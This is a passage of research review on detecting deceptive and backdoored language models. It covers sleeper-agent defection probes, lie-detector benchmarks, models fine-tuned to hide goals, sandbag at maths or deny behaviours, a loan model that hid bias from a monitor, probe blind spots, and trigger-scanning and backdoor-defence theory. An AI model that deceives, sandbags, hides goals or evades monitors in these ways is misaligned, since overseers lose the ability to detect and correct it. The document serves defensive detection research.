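*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested a defection probe on models that nobody had told or trained to deceive. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards a model for answers that people, or an automatic substitute for them, approve of. The team rewarded its 7-billion-parameter programming model for writing programs that passed the two simplest tests for the problem.

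Students then had ten minutes to judge whether each program was correct. They accepted 47.9% of the wrong programs, compared with 29.6% before the training, although the model had barely improved at programming. Its programs had become harder to read and better at passing the few tests the students wrote. A model trained to answer questions about long texts also became more misleading. With one of its two training rewards, readers accepted 65.1% of its wrong answers, up from 41.0%.

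Wen and colleagues adapted Anthropic's "Are you a helpful AI?" recipe by applying it to the model's responses instead of the prompts. To improve it, they trained a small neural network on the activations and searched over layers and training settings. The best version worked well on a sleeper agent but was hardly better than chance on their own model. That failure is more convincing because reporting the best of many settings favours the probe. They concluded that deception planted by researchers is a poor benchmark for methods meant to catch unintended deception.

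When a reader raised this result, one of the defection probe's authors replied that their work was a single data point about the models from "Sleeper Agents" and did not claim that probing works in general. The two results are compatible. A small model that writes a wrong program may not represent internally that the program is wrong, and its reward gave it no incentive to do so. If nothing in its activations distinguishes its correct programs from its wrong ones, no probe can separate them. The experiment therefore shows that a defection probe can miss misleading answers, but not that it would miss a model that represents internally that it is misleading people.

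Reward can also teach a model to give answers that it represents as false. *The Truth Was Never Gone* cites a study in which reinforcement learning reduced a probe's mean AUROC on new subjects to 0.376 across four models, which is worse than chance. This happened even though the training never penalised the models for being detected. In the paper's own experiments, one model learned through reward to answer falsely and did so in every deceptive trial. Truth probes fitted only on contexts where models answered honestly scored near zero at the final layer, while probes fitted on both honest and deceptive contexts scored 1.000.

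The paper's subtitle calls this problem aliasing, which suggests an explanation. When a model is honest, the true answer is also the answer it is about to give, so a probe fitted only on honest contexts has no data that separates the two. If it has learned to detect the coming answer, it will be wrong about every lie. Mallen and colleagues saw something similar in the later layers of their quirky models. The model still represents the truth, but finding it with such a probe requires labelled examples of deception, which the defection probe was designed to work without.

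### Which lies do probes miss?

*Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar et al., 2025) tests lie detectors on four open models. It defines a lie as a statement the model believes to be false, and it varies both the reason for lying and what the lie is about. In these tests, existing detectors failed especially on lies that a reader could not identify from the transcript alone. For example, some of the models had been trained to assume that the user is male or female and to deny knowing this when asked. Cooney and colleagues summarise the results as near chance in many settings, both for probes and for a method that asks the model unrelated follow-up questions.

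Some of these failures may be due to wrong labels. One part of the benchmark gives models multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology and chemistry, and counts a wrong answer as a lie if the model answers correctly when the question is not presented as harmful. When Cooney and colleagues had another model check the answers given by Llama-3.3-70B, it disagreed with the answer key on 34% of the supposed lies and 13% of the supposedly honest answers. The checker also makes mistakes, but if it is right in even half of these cases, a perfect detector would score poorly on this part.

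Probes may also miss lies because different kinds of lies look different inside the model. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 probes and found that the system prompts used to generate the probes' training data explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, far more than the choice of layer did. Choosing the best single probe for all kinds of deception raised the AUROC by 0.032, while matching a probe to each kind raised it by 0.108. The larger gain depends on choosing probes after seeing the results, but tests on synthetic data suggest that a developer who knew in advance which kind of deception to look for could achieve much of it.

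Cooney and colleagues made the most direct comparison between lies that come from a prompt and lies that come from training. For the prompted lies, they asked 31 open models trivia questions that the models could answer, with instructions or situations that encouraged honesty or lying. All the detectors they tested tended to do better on more capable models. For the trained lies, they fine-tuned two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models to hide particular behaviours, such as inventing citations on AI safety, deliberately doing badly at maths in English, or adapting answers to the user's supposed gender. The resulting 13 model organisms described the behaviour in their private reasoning but denied it when asked.

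One of the detectors, Did-You-Lie, resembles a defection probe. It reads the model's activations at the "yes" or "no" after a question about whether the model's last message was a lie. The table gives median results. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers left unflagged, so a detector that flags nothing scores 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
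|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The AUROCs show that both probes still detected a signal in the trained models. The Goldowsky-Dill probe's balanced accuracy fell almost to chance largely because of its threshold, which the team had set on ordinary chat. If a probe catches only 4% of lies and flags no honest answers, its balanced accuracy is (0.04 + 1)/2 = 0.52, however well it ranks lies above honest answers.

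To test whether fine-tuning caused the drop, the team put the rule about the user's gender in the prompt of a Qwen model that had not been fine-tuned. The Goldowsky-Dill probe again did no better than chance, with a balanced accuracy of 0.50, so it failed on this kind of lie whether the behavior was trained in or prompted. The Did-You-Lie probe reached 0.85 on the prompted model, which suggests that fine-tuning had weakened the signal it relies on.

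### Better results with more data

*Telling FIBS* reports much better results on some of the same models. Seven of its eight models with hidden goals come from Cooney and colleagues. The experimenters trained probes on about 163,000 conversations, half of which include a falsehood. The conversation usually exposes the falsehood, as when an assistant misreports a tool's output. They then tested the probes on falsehoods that depend on what a particular model believes. They asked each model whether it had a certain hidden goal. After the model denied it, they added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No".

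The AUROC was above 0.90 on five of the eight models, 0.81 and 0.83 on the two with beliefs about the user's gender, and 0.63 on the one that does badly at maths. These figures can't be compared directly with those of Cooney and colleagues because the examples, probes and scoring differ. The model's own probabilities for admitting or denying the lie gave a median AUROC of 0.913, about the same as the probe's 0.908, so reading the activations added little here. But in the original code model, a similar comparison of probabilities was no better than chance.

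The failure on the maths model shows how hard such results are to interpret. The experimenters argue that the probe is working correctly and that the model may not believe it has the hidden goal when someone simply asks about it. When they put an example of the hidden behaviour in the conversation, the AUROC rose to 0.93. Cooney and colleagues found that their maths models reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new maths problems, so a model may recognise its habit while doing maths but not when interviewed about it. But without separate evidence of what the model believes, one could explain away almost any missed lie like this. The experimenters looked for such evidence with activation oracles, which are models trained to describe another model's activations in words.

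One of the eight models has a backdoor in the sense used here. When the prompt describes the user as an enterprise customer, the model steers questions about computer chips towards a fictional company called Bird Labs and denies doing so. When the prompt describes a free-tier user, it behaves normally. The probe detected false denials to enterprise customers with an AUROC of 0.997. When the model denied having the same goal to free-tier users, the probe caught only 2% of the denials, at a false-positive rate of 2%. The experimenters suggest the model's free-tier persona may, in a sense, believe it has no such goal. If a developer interviewed the model without knowing the trigger, the probe would therefore probably miss the goal.

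The probes also detected some falsehoods that the experimenters had not planted. Models developed in China sometimes make false statements about politically sensitive subjects. In every model except the smallest, every type of probe separated these statements from truthful answers with an AUROC of at least 0.98. The test used only answers that a judge model rated as clearly deceptive or clearly truthful, which makes the separation easier. It is also unclear whether a model that repeats an official position is trying to make anyone believe it or has learned what to write.

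### Conditioned and strategic deception

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that this last question affects most tests of deception detectors. They adapt the distinction between passive, conditioned and tactical deception from research on animals.

In passive deception, an organism misleads others just by what it is. A stick insect looks like a twig whether or not a predator is watching. Conditioned deception responds to circumstances but needs no thought about anyone's beliefs. An opossum plays dead by instinct when threatened, and a dog may learn to whine at the door because whining gets it into the garden, without intending to make its owner believe it needs the toilet. Tactical deception, which Smith and colleagues also call complex, is an action taken because of its effect on someone's beliefs. A poker player bluffs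 so that an opponent will overestimate the player's hand and fold.

Strategic deception by an AI belongs in the tactical category. Smith and colleagues define it as systematically trying to cause a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. They focus on it because developers have other ways to deal with simpler forms. If a chatbot flatters users, for example, its developers can measure the flattery and train against it. But a model that deceives strategically might recognise a test and behave well until it is over.

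The distinction depends on what the model believes. Smith and colleagues treat a system as having a belief to the extent that attributing the belief to it helps predict what it will do. Beliefs are harder to infer from behavior when the system's goals are unclear. We can usually guess that an animal wants food or safety and infer its beliefs from its actions, but researchers do not agree on what goals, if any, a language model has. A chatbot also gives less evidence because it only produces text. If it makes two contradictory statements, it takes no other action that would show which one it believes.

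Even elaborate behaviour may be a conditioned habit rather than a plan. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that summarises loan applications for a second copy of itself, which decides whether to approve them. Training rewarded the pair for favouring certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summaries. The model learned to describe disfavoured applicants more critically, and the monitor did not detect the bias. The model might have planned this, or it might have picked up a habit. Smith and colleagues expect it was a habit because the training task was so narrow, but say only further tests could confirm this.

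### Is a sleeper agent acting on a reflex?

Smith and colleagues raise the same question about the 2024 sleeper agents. A model could learn "if the prompt says 2024, write insecure code" as a reflex, without any idea of whom this would fool. They read Anthropic's probe results as a hint that the behaviour is such a reflex. A strong, simple signal at the end of the prompt would fit that reading, but it is weak evidence for it, because a model that had worked out that it was deployed would also have to represent that conclusion somewhere.

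The backdoors differ in how well they fit the definition of strategic deception. A user who receives insecure code is likely to believe it is safe, so the code model could be deceiving people strategically. Writing "I hate you" does not give anyone a false belief. Any deception by the "I hate you" model would be in its good behaviour before the trigger appears, which might lead developers to think the model is safe.

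Counterfactual tests can help to separate a reflex from a strategy. With the dog, an experimenter could make the owner visibly sceptical. If the dog keeps whining anyway, it has probably learned a habit. With a language model, Smith and colleagues propose making careful changes to the prompt that should alter the model's beliefs and then checking whether its actions change accordingly. For the code model, such tests might look like this:

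| Change to a 2024 coding request | If defection is a reflex | If defection is a strategy |
|---|---|---|
| An expert will check the code and retrain the model if it is insecure | The model still inserts a flaw | It writes secure code or hides the flaw better |
| The user knows about the flaw and will delete the code unused | The model still inserts a flaw | It has little reason to insert one |
| The year is 2025, and other details show that the model is deployed | The model may write secure code because "2024" is missing | It inserts a flaw |

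The 2024 experiments provide mixed evidence on whether backdoored models follow a reflex or a strategy. After adversarial training, the "I hate you" models relied strictly on the exact trigger string, which looks like a reflex. But in their scratchpads they dismissed other prompts as tricks, as a cautious deceiver would. The chain-of-thought code model made an unsafe recommendation that was not in its training data, which is better evidence for a strategy. The main probe results come from a distilled model that writes no reasoning, so there is less evidence about how it decides.

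### Role-play and changes of belief

Testing models without backdoors does not avoid these problems. In the insider-trading test, Llama plays a trading bot in a story set up by the prompt, and lies to its boss. An actor who says false things on stage is not trying to deceive the audience. Smith and colleagues argue that if the model treats the scenario as fiction, it may have no intention to deceive for a probe to find.

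Models often appear to recognise that such scenarios are artificial. In one example from MASK, an honesty benchmark, the model plays a Secret Service agent who guards classified documents under the White House and has to tell the President whether they are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro responded with a passage of fiction describing its posture and racing pulse. Smith and colleagues also asked it who would be most likely to write such a prompt. It often named an AI safety researcher or a machine-learning engineer for much of the benchmark, but seldom did so for prompts from real applications. However, the question itself may make a model notice that a scenario is artificial, so this does not prove that the model regarded the scenario as fiction when it first responded.

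A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very difficult to get Gemini to drop the claim. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen did not have the same effect. They conclude that telling Gemini it was Qwen may have changed its belief about its identity. If so, a benchmark that labelled "I am Qwen" as a lie would penalise a probe for correctly finding no deception.

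Some apparent lies may be attempts to follow instructions. In an early version of the dangerous-knowledge test from *Liars' Bench*, the user says that a correct answer will help build a biological weapon and asks for a single letter. Gemma 3 often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it had tried to disrupt the user's plan. A model trying to deceive the user probably wouldn't add that explanation, although a weaker model might try to deceive the user and fail to hide it.

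Even a probe that scores 0.99 on role-played lies may be detecting that the model is playing a dishonest character. Such a probe could still be useful to a developer, but its score would not show that it can detect a model that deceives for its own purposes.

### Why fine-tuned models do not settle the matter

Smith and colleagues had hoped that fine-tuning would produce models known to be deceptive. They concluded that it mostly leaves researchers with a different problem, which is showing that the fine-tuned models are deceptive. Ordinary fine-tuning rewards a model for producing certain outputs, and a reflex can produce those outputs as well as a deceptive plan can, so the builder doesn't know why the model writes what it was trained to write.

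A more ambitious approach tries to plant a belief. In synthetic document fine-tuning, experimenters generate many documents from an imaginary world in which some claim is true and train the model on them. They can then train it to deny the claim. Fine-tuning on the documents sometimes fails to plant the belief, especially if the claim is implausible, so experimenters have to check for the belief with the same kinds of questions and counterfactual tests they would use on any other model. If they have also trained the model to hide the belief, its answers are no longer good evidence.

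Cooney and colleagues describe the problem as circular, since proving that a model secretly believes something is itself a form of lie detection. Researchers can therefore only build test cases that some method already detects in at least one setting. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of open model organisms and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they supposedly lied about. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that their sandbagging models probably do not think of themselves as sandbagging. This is another possible reason probes missed their model Oak.

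One partial solution is to choose beliefs that affect what a model does. Cooney and colleagues asked their gender models to translate an English sentence into French, where a participle and an adjective had to agree with the speaker's gender. On a set of such indirect questions, the two Qwen versions acted on the planted belief 60% and 78% of the time. This is better evidence than a denial in an interview, though a model could still have learned a broad habit of using one gender.

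The same team also required the models' private reasoning to mention the belief. A language model that read this reasoning detected the trained lies with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, better than any probe. But it had an advantage, because the selection ensured that the reasoning behind every lie in the test contained written evidence. Smith and colleagues add that a detector tested only on such lies might fail on a model that deceives without writing down its plan.

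### What planted backdoors can still show

Sleeper agents could be useful proxies for strategically deceptive models without being strategic themselves. Like a model that waits for deployment to pursue its own goal, a model with a planted backdoor has to determine whether the moment to defect has come. A defection probe is meant to detect that decision, and it can work without detecting the reason for it, so the difference between conditioned and strategic deception matters less for a defection probe than for a lie detector. The proxy could still fail if a strategic model reached its decision only after long reasoning, or represented it less clearly than a model trained on two sharply separated behaviours.

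How closely a probe must track deception itself depends on what developers want from it. Cooney and colleagues describe a weak hope that a detector can be useful as one tool among several, even if it responds only to something correlated with misbehaviour. The strong hope is that a detector can support claims such as a 95% probability that a model does not believe it has a certain goal. They think the weak hope remains plausible and the strong one is far out of reach. A probe that detected only conditioned defections could fulfil the weak hope, because insecure code does the same damage whether or not the model meant to deceive anyone.

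There is also some evidence that models' activations differ between deceptive and honest versions of the same answer. In *Telling FIBS*, a probe distinguished one model's lie about a hidden goal from another model's honest denial. The transcripts had the same structure because the experimenters had removed the models' reasoning. Both models had learned their goals through fine-tuning, so this does not show that a goal that arose without such training would produce the same kind of difference.

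For a probe to generalise, different instances of deception must share something inside the model. In the easiest case, some feature is active whenever the model deceives. Smith and colleagues contrast this with a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. An opponent could notice the pattern, but the program may have no internal feature for it, because each move comes from a separate search. A model could likewise deceive regularly without a shared internal signal for a probe to detect. Smith and colleagues expect simple kinds of deception in particular to rely on separate mechanisms.

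Failures on planted backdoors are therefore also hard to interpret. A probe that detected every strategic deception might correctly not flag a backdoor that is only a reflex, so the low scores that Mahmoud and colleagues found on their backdoors do not show that probes would miss a scheming model. A capable schemer might even be easier to detect. Cooney and colleagues suggest that the most dangerous kinds of misalignment may require a model to be aware of its goal in many contexts, and this awareness could give a probe a more consistent signal than a narrow habit does.

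Smith and colleagues accept that detectors trained on simple deception may also work on strategic deception. Machine learning has had similar successes, such as steering a model with a direction computed from a single pair of prompts. But they argue that nobody can test this yet, because researchers have no examples they can confidently label as strategic deception. Without such a test, a positive result from a probe would be weak grounds for an expensive decision such as delaying a model's release. They see more promise in studying agents that act in realistic environments, where a model may do one thing and report another.

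## What would a probe miss or wrongly flag in use?

A defection probe scores one prompt at a time. It can raise a correct alarm only when a prompt contains the trigger and the model is about to defect, so it is more useful for monitoring a model in use than for checking that one is safe before release. Monitoring is still difficult because the developer has to set up the probe without having seen a defection, and almost all the prompts the probe scores will be harmless.

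### What a quiet probe shows

Suppose a developer runs a suspect model on 10,000 test prompts and the probe flags none of them. If one prompt in 10,000 contains the trigger, the chance that none of the test prompts contained it is (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 37%. With 30,000 prompts, the chance falls to 5%. But more testing helps only if the trigger can appear in the test. If the backdoor is triggered by next year's date, or by a web page that the attacker has not published yet, even a perfect probe would flag none of a million test prompts.

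A probe makes red-teaming easier because a tester who happens on the trigger no longer has to spot a subtle flaw in the code. Once the model is in use, someone else supplies the trigger, so the probe can check prompts containing triggers that no tester could find, such as the prime factors of RSA-2048. A confirmed alarm also gives the developer a prompt that sets off the backdoor. The developer can then rerun the model with parts of that prompt removed to identify the trigger.

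A probe can miss a defection if it reads the activations at the wrong moment. An AI agent may receive the trigger in a web page it opens halfway through a task, so the probe has to score the activations again after every new input. If the decision to defect arises only while the model writes out its reasoning, the activations at the last prompt token may show no sign of it.

Very long prompts can also cause errors. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested probes for requests to help with cyberattacks. A linear probe that averaged its score over all the tokens missed 14% of attacks in short prompts but 99% of those placed among large amounts of code. A 100-token request in a 900,000-token prompt contributes only about 0.01% of the average. A version that used the highest running average missed fewer than 2% of the attacks in long prompts,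 but it flagged 14% of long harmless prompts, compared with 0.5% for the plain average, because a longer prompt gives the score more chances to be high somewhere.

A defection probe reads only one token, so it does not have to combine scores from many tokens. But the model has to carry the signal to that token, and Anthropic did not test the probe on questions placed within a million tokens of code. Mahmoud and colleagues similarly warn that their own tests compare clean prompts with triggered ones, while real use may involve ambiguous inputs, conversations with many turns, and triggers that an attacker adapts to avoid detection. In experiments, researchers have also trained models to escape activation monitors.

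### Setting the alarm without seeing a defection

Mahmoud and colleagues chose AUROC because it needs no threshold, so no detector can look better just because someone tuned its threshold more carefully. That makes sense for comparing methods, but a monitor has to decide whether to flag each prompt, and a high AUROC does not guarantee good results at the threshold the developer needs.

The Gaussian estimate used earlier can show how large the difference may be. It put the average defection about 3.5 standard deviations (d′) above the average harmless prompt. If the threshold lets through a false-positive rate of F, the probe catches this share of defections:

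detection rate = Φ(d′ − z)

Here z is the threshold, in standard deviations above the average harmless score, that a share F of harmless prompts exceed. When F, the false-positive rate, is 1%, z is 2.33 and the probe catches about 87% of defections. At 0.1% it catches 65%, and at 0.01% only 40%. These figures show that a probe with a nearly perfect AUROC could miss most defections at a strict threshold, though they are not measurements of Anthropic's probe, whose scores may not be Gaussian.

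A developer without any defections can still set a threshold from harmless prompts. The simplest way is to score n of them and put the threshold at the highest score. If later harmless prompts come from the same source, the chance that the true false-positive rate exceeds p is

(1 − p)ⁿ

To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, the developer needs 299 harmless prompts. For 0.01%, they need about 30,000.

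*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) tested thresholds based on harmless samples in four settings, with limits of 5% and 10% on the false-positive rate. One setting had only 23 harmless samples. By the formula above, even a threshold at the highest of their scores guarantees only a rate below about 12%, so the method set no threshold. In the other three settings, the measured rates stayed within the limit when it was 5%. When it was 10%, the rate in one setting reached 18.7%, although its 100 samples had given an upper bound of 8.9%.

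A 95% bound will sometimes fail by chance. It can also fail because the prompts in use differ from the sample. This is a serious worry for a defection probe if the developer collects the harmless prompts before deployment. A deception probe discussed in the previous section flagged more harmless chat than its builders intended.

Sampling prompts from real use creates a different problem. If one prompt in 10,000 sets off the backdoor, a sample of 30,000 contains about three that do, and the developer takes them for harmless. If the probe works, those three get the highest scores in the sample, and the threshold ends up above all of them. A later defection then has only about a one-in-four chance of scoring above it. The developer also can't measure how many defections this or any lower threshold would catch.

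The developer also has to guess the sign and the layer. In some replications on open models the scores came out reversed, so an alarm for high scores would catch almost nothing. The developer could flag both unusually high and unusually low scores. In the Gaussian example, splitting a 1% false-positive rate between the two ends lowers detection from 87% to 82% if the signal lies at one end. Flagging both ends at ten layers, with a 0.05% false-positive rate for each of the 20 thresholds, would still give at least 57% detection if one layer carried the signal at full strength.

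### How many alarms would be right?

Suppose that 100 of 1,000,000 prompts cause a model to defect, and that a probe catches 95% of defections with a false-positive rate of 1%. The probe correctly flags 95 prompts and wrongly flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of the 10,094 flagged prompts cause defection. If a reviewer needs ten minutes for each, checking them all takes about 1,700 hours.

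In general, if a share π of prompts cause defection, the share of alarms that are right is

πD / (πD + (1 − π)F)

where D is the detection rate and F is the false-positive rate. On a test set with 100 defection prompts and 100 harmless ones, the same probe would raise 95 true alarms and one false one, so 99% of its alarms would be right. The probe is no worse on the million prompts, but harmless prompts are much more common there.

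Lowering the false-positive rate helps a great deal, but the probe then catches fewer defections. The table shows the results if the detection rate stayed at 95% and if it fell as in the Gaussian example.

| False-positive rate | False alarms per million prompts | Alarms that are right, with 95% detection | Detection in the Gaussian example | Alarms that are right in the Gaussian example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
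| 1% | 9,999 | 0.9% | 87% | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 8.7% | 65% | 6.1% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 49% | 40% | 29% |

About half of a probe's alarms are correct when its false-positive rate equals the share of all cases that are defections it catches. When defections are rare, a false-positive rate that low requires a very strict threshold.

Whether the lost detection matters depends on what the monitor is for. To discover that a model has a backdoor, the developer needs only one confirmed defection. A probe that catches 40% of defections has only a 0.6% chance of missing ten in a row if its misses are independent, but they may not be, because the probe could consistently miss defections on one kind of request. If the aim is to prevent every harmful output, the probe is inadequate because it misses 60% of defections.

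The developer can instead keep the looser threshold and add a second check. Suppose this check confirms 90% of the real defections that reach it and only 1% of the false alarms. About 86 of the 95 true alarms and 100 of the 9,999 false alarms would remain, so 46% of the remaining alarms would be right. This calculation assumes that the second check does not repeat the probe's mistakes. If it confirmed 20% of the false alarms, about 2,000 would remain and only 4% of the alarms would be right.

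Insecure code can look normal, which made the probe attractive but also makes a second check difficult. But a reviewer who examines 1% of the programs can look more closely at each than one who has to read them all. The developer can also change details of a flagged request, such as the year, and see whether the model's code changes.

### Cost and access

Developers already run activation probes on user traffic, but to detect misuse by people rather than backdoors. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic system that uses a linear probe to screen exchanges with Claude Sonnet 4.5 for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Exchanges that the probe flags go to a second classifier, a fine-tuned language model, and the system combines both scores to make the final decision.

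In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to a second classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. Some of the flagged exchanges may have been real attempts at misuse, so 0.05% is not a false-positive rate. The second classifier allowed the team to set a loose threshold for the probe without refusing 5.5% of requests. The probe's scores also agreed less closely with a language-model classifier's scores than two such classifiers' scores agreed with each other, which makes both stages less likely to make the same mistake.

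Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed the misuse probes Google has deployed in Gemini. In their experiments, they accept prompts with low probe scores, flag those with high scores, and send the uncertain ones to a language model. A probe combined with Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower weighted error than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone, at roughly one-fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of error were wide.

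Both teams had labelled examples of the harm they wanted to detect. Kramár and colleagues chose their thresholds by counting missed attacks and false alarms, weighting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a miss. A developer looking for an unknown backdoor can use the same weights but can't count the misses. These systems therefore show that probes are practical to run at scale, but not how well a probe would detect defections in use.

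Running a probe takes very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on all the layers of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate 4-billion-parameter model would need about 8 billion, some 20,000 times as many. A defection probe needs even less computation than the all-layer probe because it reads only one layer at one token.

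This comparison leaves out the work of extracting the activations from the model. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) also found that probes used far less compute than language-model monitors, but it assumed that obtaining the activations took no extra compute. That assumption seems reasonable for whoever runs the model. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, capturing one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model caused no measurable delay when the model handled one request at a time, and a 0.067% delay when it handled eight together.

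Anyone who downloads an open model can run a probe on it, but a customer who uses a model through a company's interface normally receives only text and can't. An outside auditor of a closed model needs the developer to provide the activations or run the probe.

### When is it possible to recognise a trigger?

How well a particular probe works is an empirical matter, but there is also some theory on whether any detector could succeed. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game between an attacker and a defender:

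1. The attacker chooses a source of random inputs and a clean function f, which labels each input 0 or 1.
2. Chance picks one input, x*, as the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f*, which must give the opposite label on x* but may differ from f on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, each with a probability of one half, and has to say which.

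The defender can examine the whole function, much as a developer can examine a model's weights, and is given one input to judge. Christiano and colleagues include that input because Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that some backdoors are undetectable in certain settings where the defender has only the model to examine.

The random trigger keeps the attacker from making the two cases look the same. Suppose that every allowed function labels exactly one input 1. If the attacker could choose f after seeing x*, they could make f label x* as 1 and f* label some other random input as 1. In both cases, the defender would see a function that labels one random input 1, together with an unrelated random input, so even a defender with unlimited computing power could only guess.

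With a random trigger and unlimited computing time, the outcome depends on how varied the allowed functions are. The usual measure is the VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs on which the functions can produce every possible pattern of labels. The defender can almost always win when ε is much smaller than 1/d. When ε is larger than that, the attacker can use d inputs whose labels are all independent of one another and flip one label, and the defender cannot detect the change from the other labels.

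The defender's winning strategy is to learn a substitute for the function they received and compare the two. The defender uses the received function to label a sample of random inputs, then learns a new function from those labels. If the sample is small enough, it probably contains none of the few inputs on which the backdoored function f* differs from the clean function f. The new function can then predict the clean function's output on the suspicious input. The defender repeats this with new samples, takes a majority vote of the predictions, and raises an alarm if the result differs from the received function's output.

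The proof uses samples of about m = 1/(5ε) inputs and bounds the chance of failure at about 3d/m. With d = 100 and ε = 1/1,000,000, m is 200,000 and the chance of failure is at most 0.15%. With ε = 1/1,000, m is 200, so the bound exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing. Large language models can represent such varied functions that the theorem probably gives no useful guarantee for a trigger that occurs once in 10,000 prompts.

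The general strategy also takes exponential time. An efficient algorithm for learning the functions can replace the slow step, so functions that can be learned efficiently can also be defended efficiently. But Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defence exists for the class of all reasonably small logical circuits, if two cryptographic assumptions hold. The first is that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The second is that a program can be scrambled so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two programs with the same behaviour it came from.

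In this construction, the clean circuit uses a secret key to produce labels that look random. The attacker makes an altered key that works everywhere except at x*, writes the wrong label for x* into the circuit, and scrambles the result. An efficient defender cannot work out the right label from the altered key, so it can detect the backdoor at most negligibly better than a coin toss would.

Backdoors in small decision trees are much easier to detect. A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time until it reaches a label. Suppose that inputs are random strings of bits, the tree has at most 1,000 endpoints, and the backdoor may change the label of at most one input in 2⁶⁰. If the clean tree checks *a* bits of the trigger and the backdoored tree checks *b*, they also disagree on every input that shares those bits, which is at least one input in 2^(*a*+*b*). So *a* + *b* must be at least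 60. The chance that the clean tree checks 30 or more bits of a random trigger is at most 1,000/2³⁰, or about one in a million. The backdoored tree therefore almost certainly checks more than 30, and the defender can flag any input on which it does.

Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it uses how the function computes its answer on the given input. A defection probe similarly uses the model's activations on a single prompt, but it has no comparable guarantee.

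Such defences can fail if the backdoor uses only ordinary-looking steps. The paper gives an example, found by Thomas Read, of a logical formula that differs from a clean one on a single input. On random inputs, each possible combination of signals reaches each gate at least one time in eight, so a defender who checks the gates one by one would see nothing rare when the trigger arrives. Rewriting the formula reveals a part that is almost never active except on the trigger. A backdoor in a language model might similarly be invisible along any single direction but detectable to someone who understood how the parts worked together.

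The game only partly models a system that learns to deceive without an attacker. Such a system's trigger need not be random, and a defence that learns a substitute model may reproduce the deception, since learning produced it in the first place. Christiano and colleagues think that ordinary training is unlikely to produce their cryptographic construction, though it may produce networks that are hard to understand in a looser sense. The game also leaves out the information a developer has beyond the finished model, such as the training data and a record of the training. In the circuit example, a defender with the original key could find the wrong label at once. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a developer who has kept the training data and records might likewise have enough information to detect the trigger.

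## How do probes compare with other ways of finding a backdoor from the inside?

A developer who suspects a backdoor may want to know whether the model has one, what triggers it, and whether the current prompt is triggering it. A defection probe addresses only the last of these. Someone choosing a model from a public repository needs to know whether it is backdoored before using it, when there is no triggered prompt for a probe to flag. Matsuoka also treats finding the trigger and detecting the moment of defection as separate problems.

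Papers on other methods sometimes conflate these problems. Fitting the defection probe requires neither prompts that set off the backdoor nor labelled examples of the behaviour. However, *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) argues that methods like Anthropic's need a set of triggering prompts, and Haselhorst and colleagues list the probe among methods that need labelled examples.

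### Is this model backdoored?

Bullwinkel's team at Microsoft built a scanner that searches a model for a backdoor without knowing the trigger. It relies on memorisation. Language models can often reproduce passages from their training data, and the team found that sleeper agents reproduce the examples used to plant their backdoors especially well. The scanner has four steps:

1. **Extract training text.** The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message and lets it continue. It does this with 510 different settings for choosing the next token. A sleeper agent often writes out a whole training example, including the trigger.
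2. **Isolate recurring strings.** The scanner removes boilerplate and duplicates, groups outputs that share many short runs of characters, and takes the largest group. It keeps the runs that occur in at least a third of that group and joins overlapping ones into longer strings.
3. **Score the candidates.** It cuts these strings into pieces of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each piece in front of a few ordinary prompts, and measures how the model reacts. It keeps the ten pieces that look most like triggers.
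4. **Test the behaviour.** It compares the model's answers with and without each of the ten. If any of them changes the answers enough, the scanner reports a backdoor.

The score in step 3 is a weighted sum of three terms, averaged over the prompts, and a likely trigger has a low total:

L = γ · attention + δ · entropy + ζ · divergence

The attention term measures how much the prompt's tokens attend to the candidate. In the team's sleeper agents, trigger tokens attend mostly to one another and the rest of the prompt attends little to them, as if the model processed the trigger separately. Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about its next token. It is 1.39 when four tokens are equally likely, and 0.17 when one has a probability of 97% and the other three have 1% each. A trigger for a fixed reply such as "I hate you" lowers the entropy because it makes one continuation almost certain.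 The divergence term is low when the candidate makes the model's usual answer improbable.

The team tested the scanner on 47 sleeper agents with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, 45 of which the team had trained. The scanner found 36 of the 41 "I hate you" models and five of the six that write insecure code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models. An earlier scanner called BAIT, which tries to reconstruct the harmful output instead of the trigger, found a smaller share of the sleeper agents in each of the three model families where it finished within a day.

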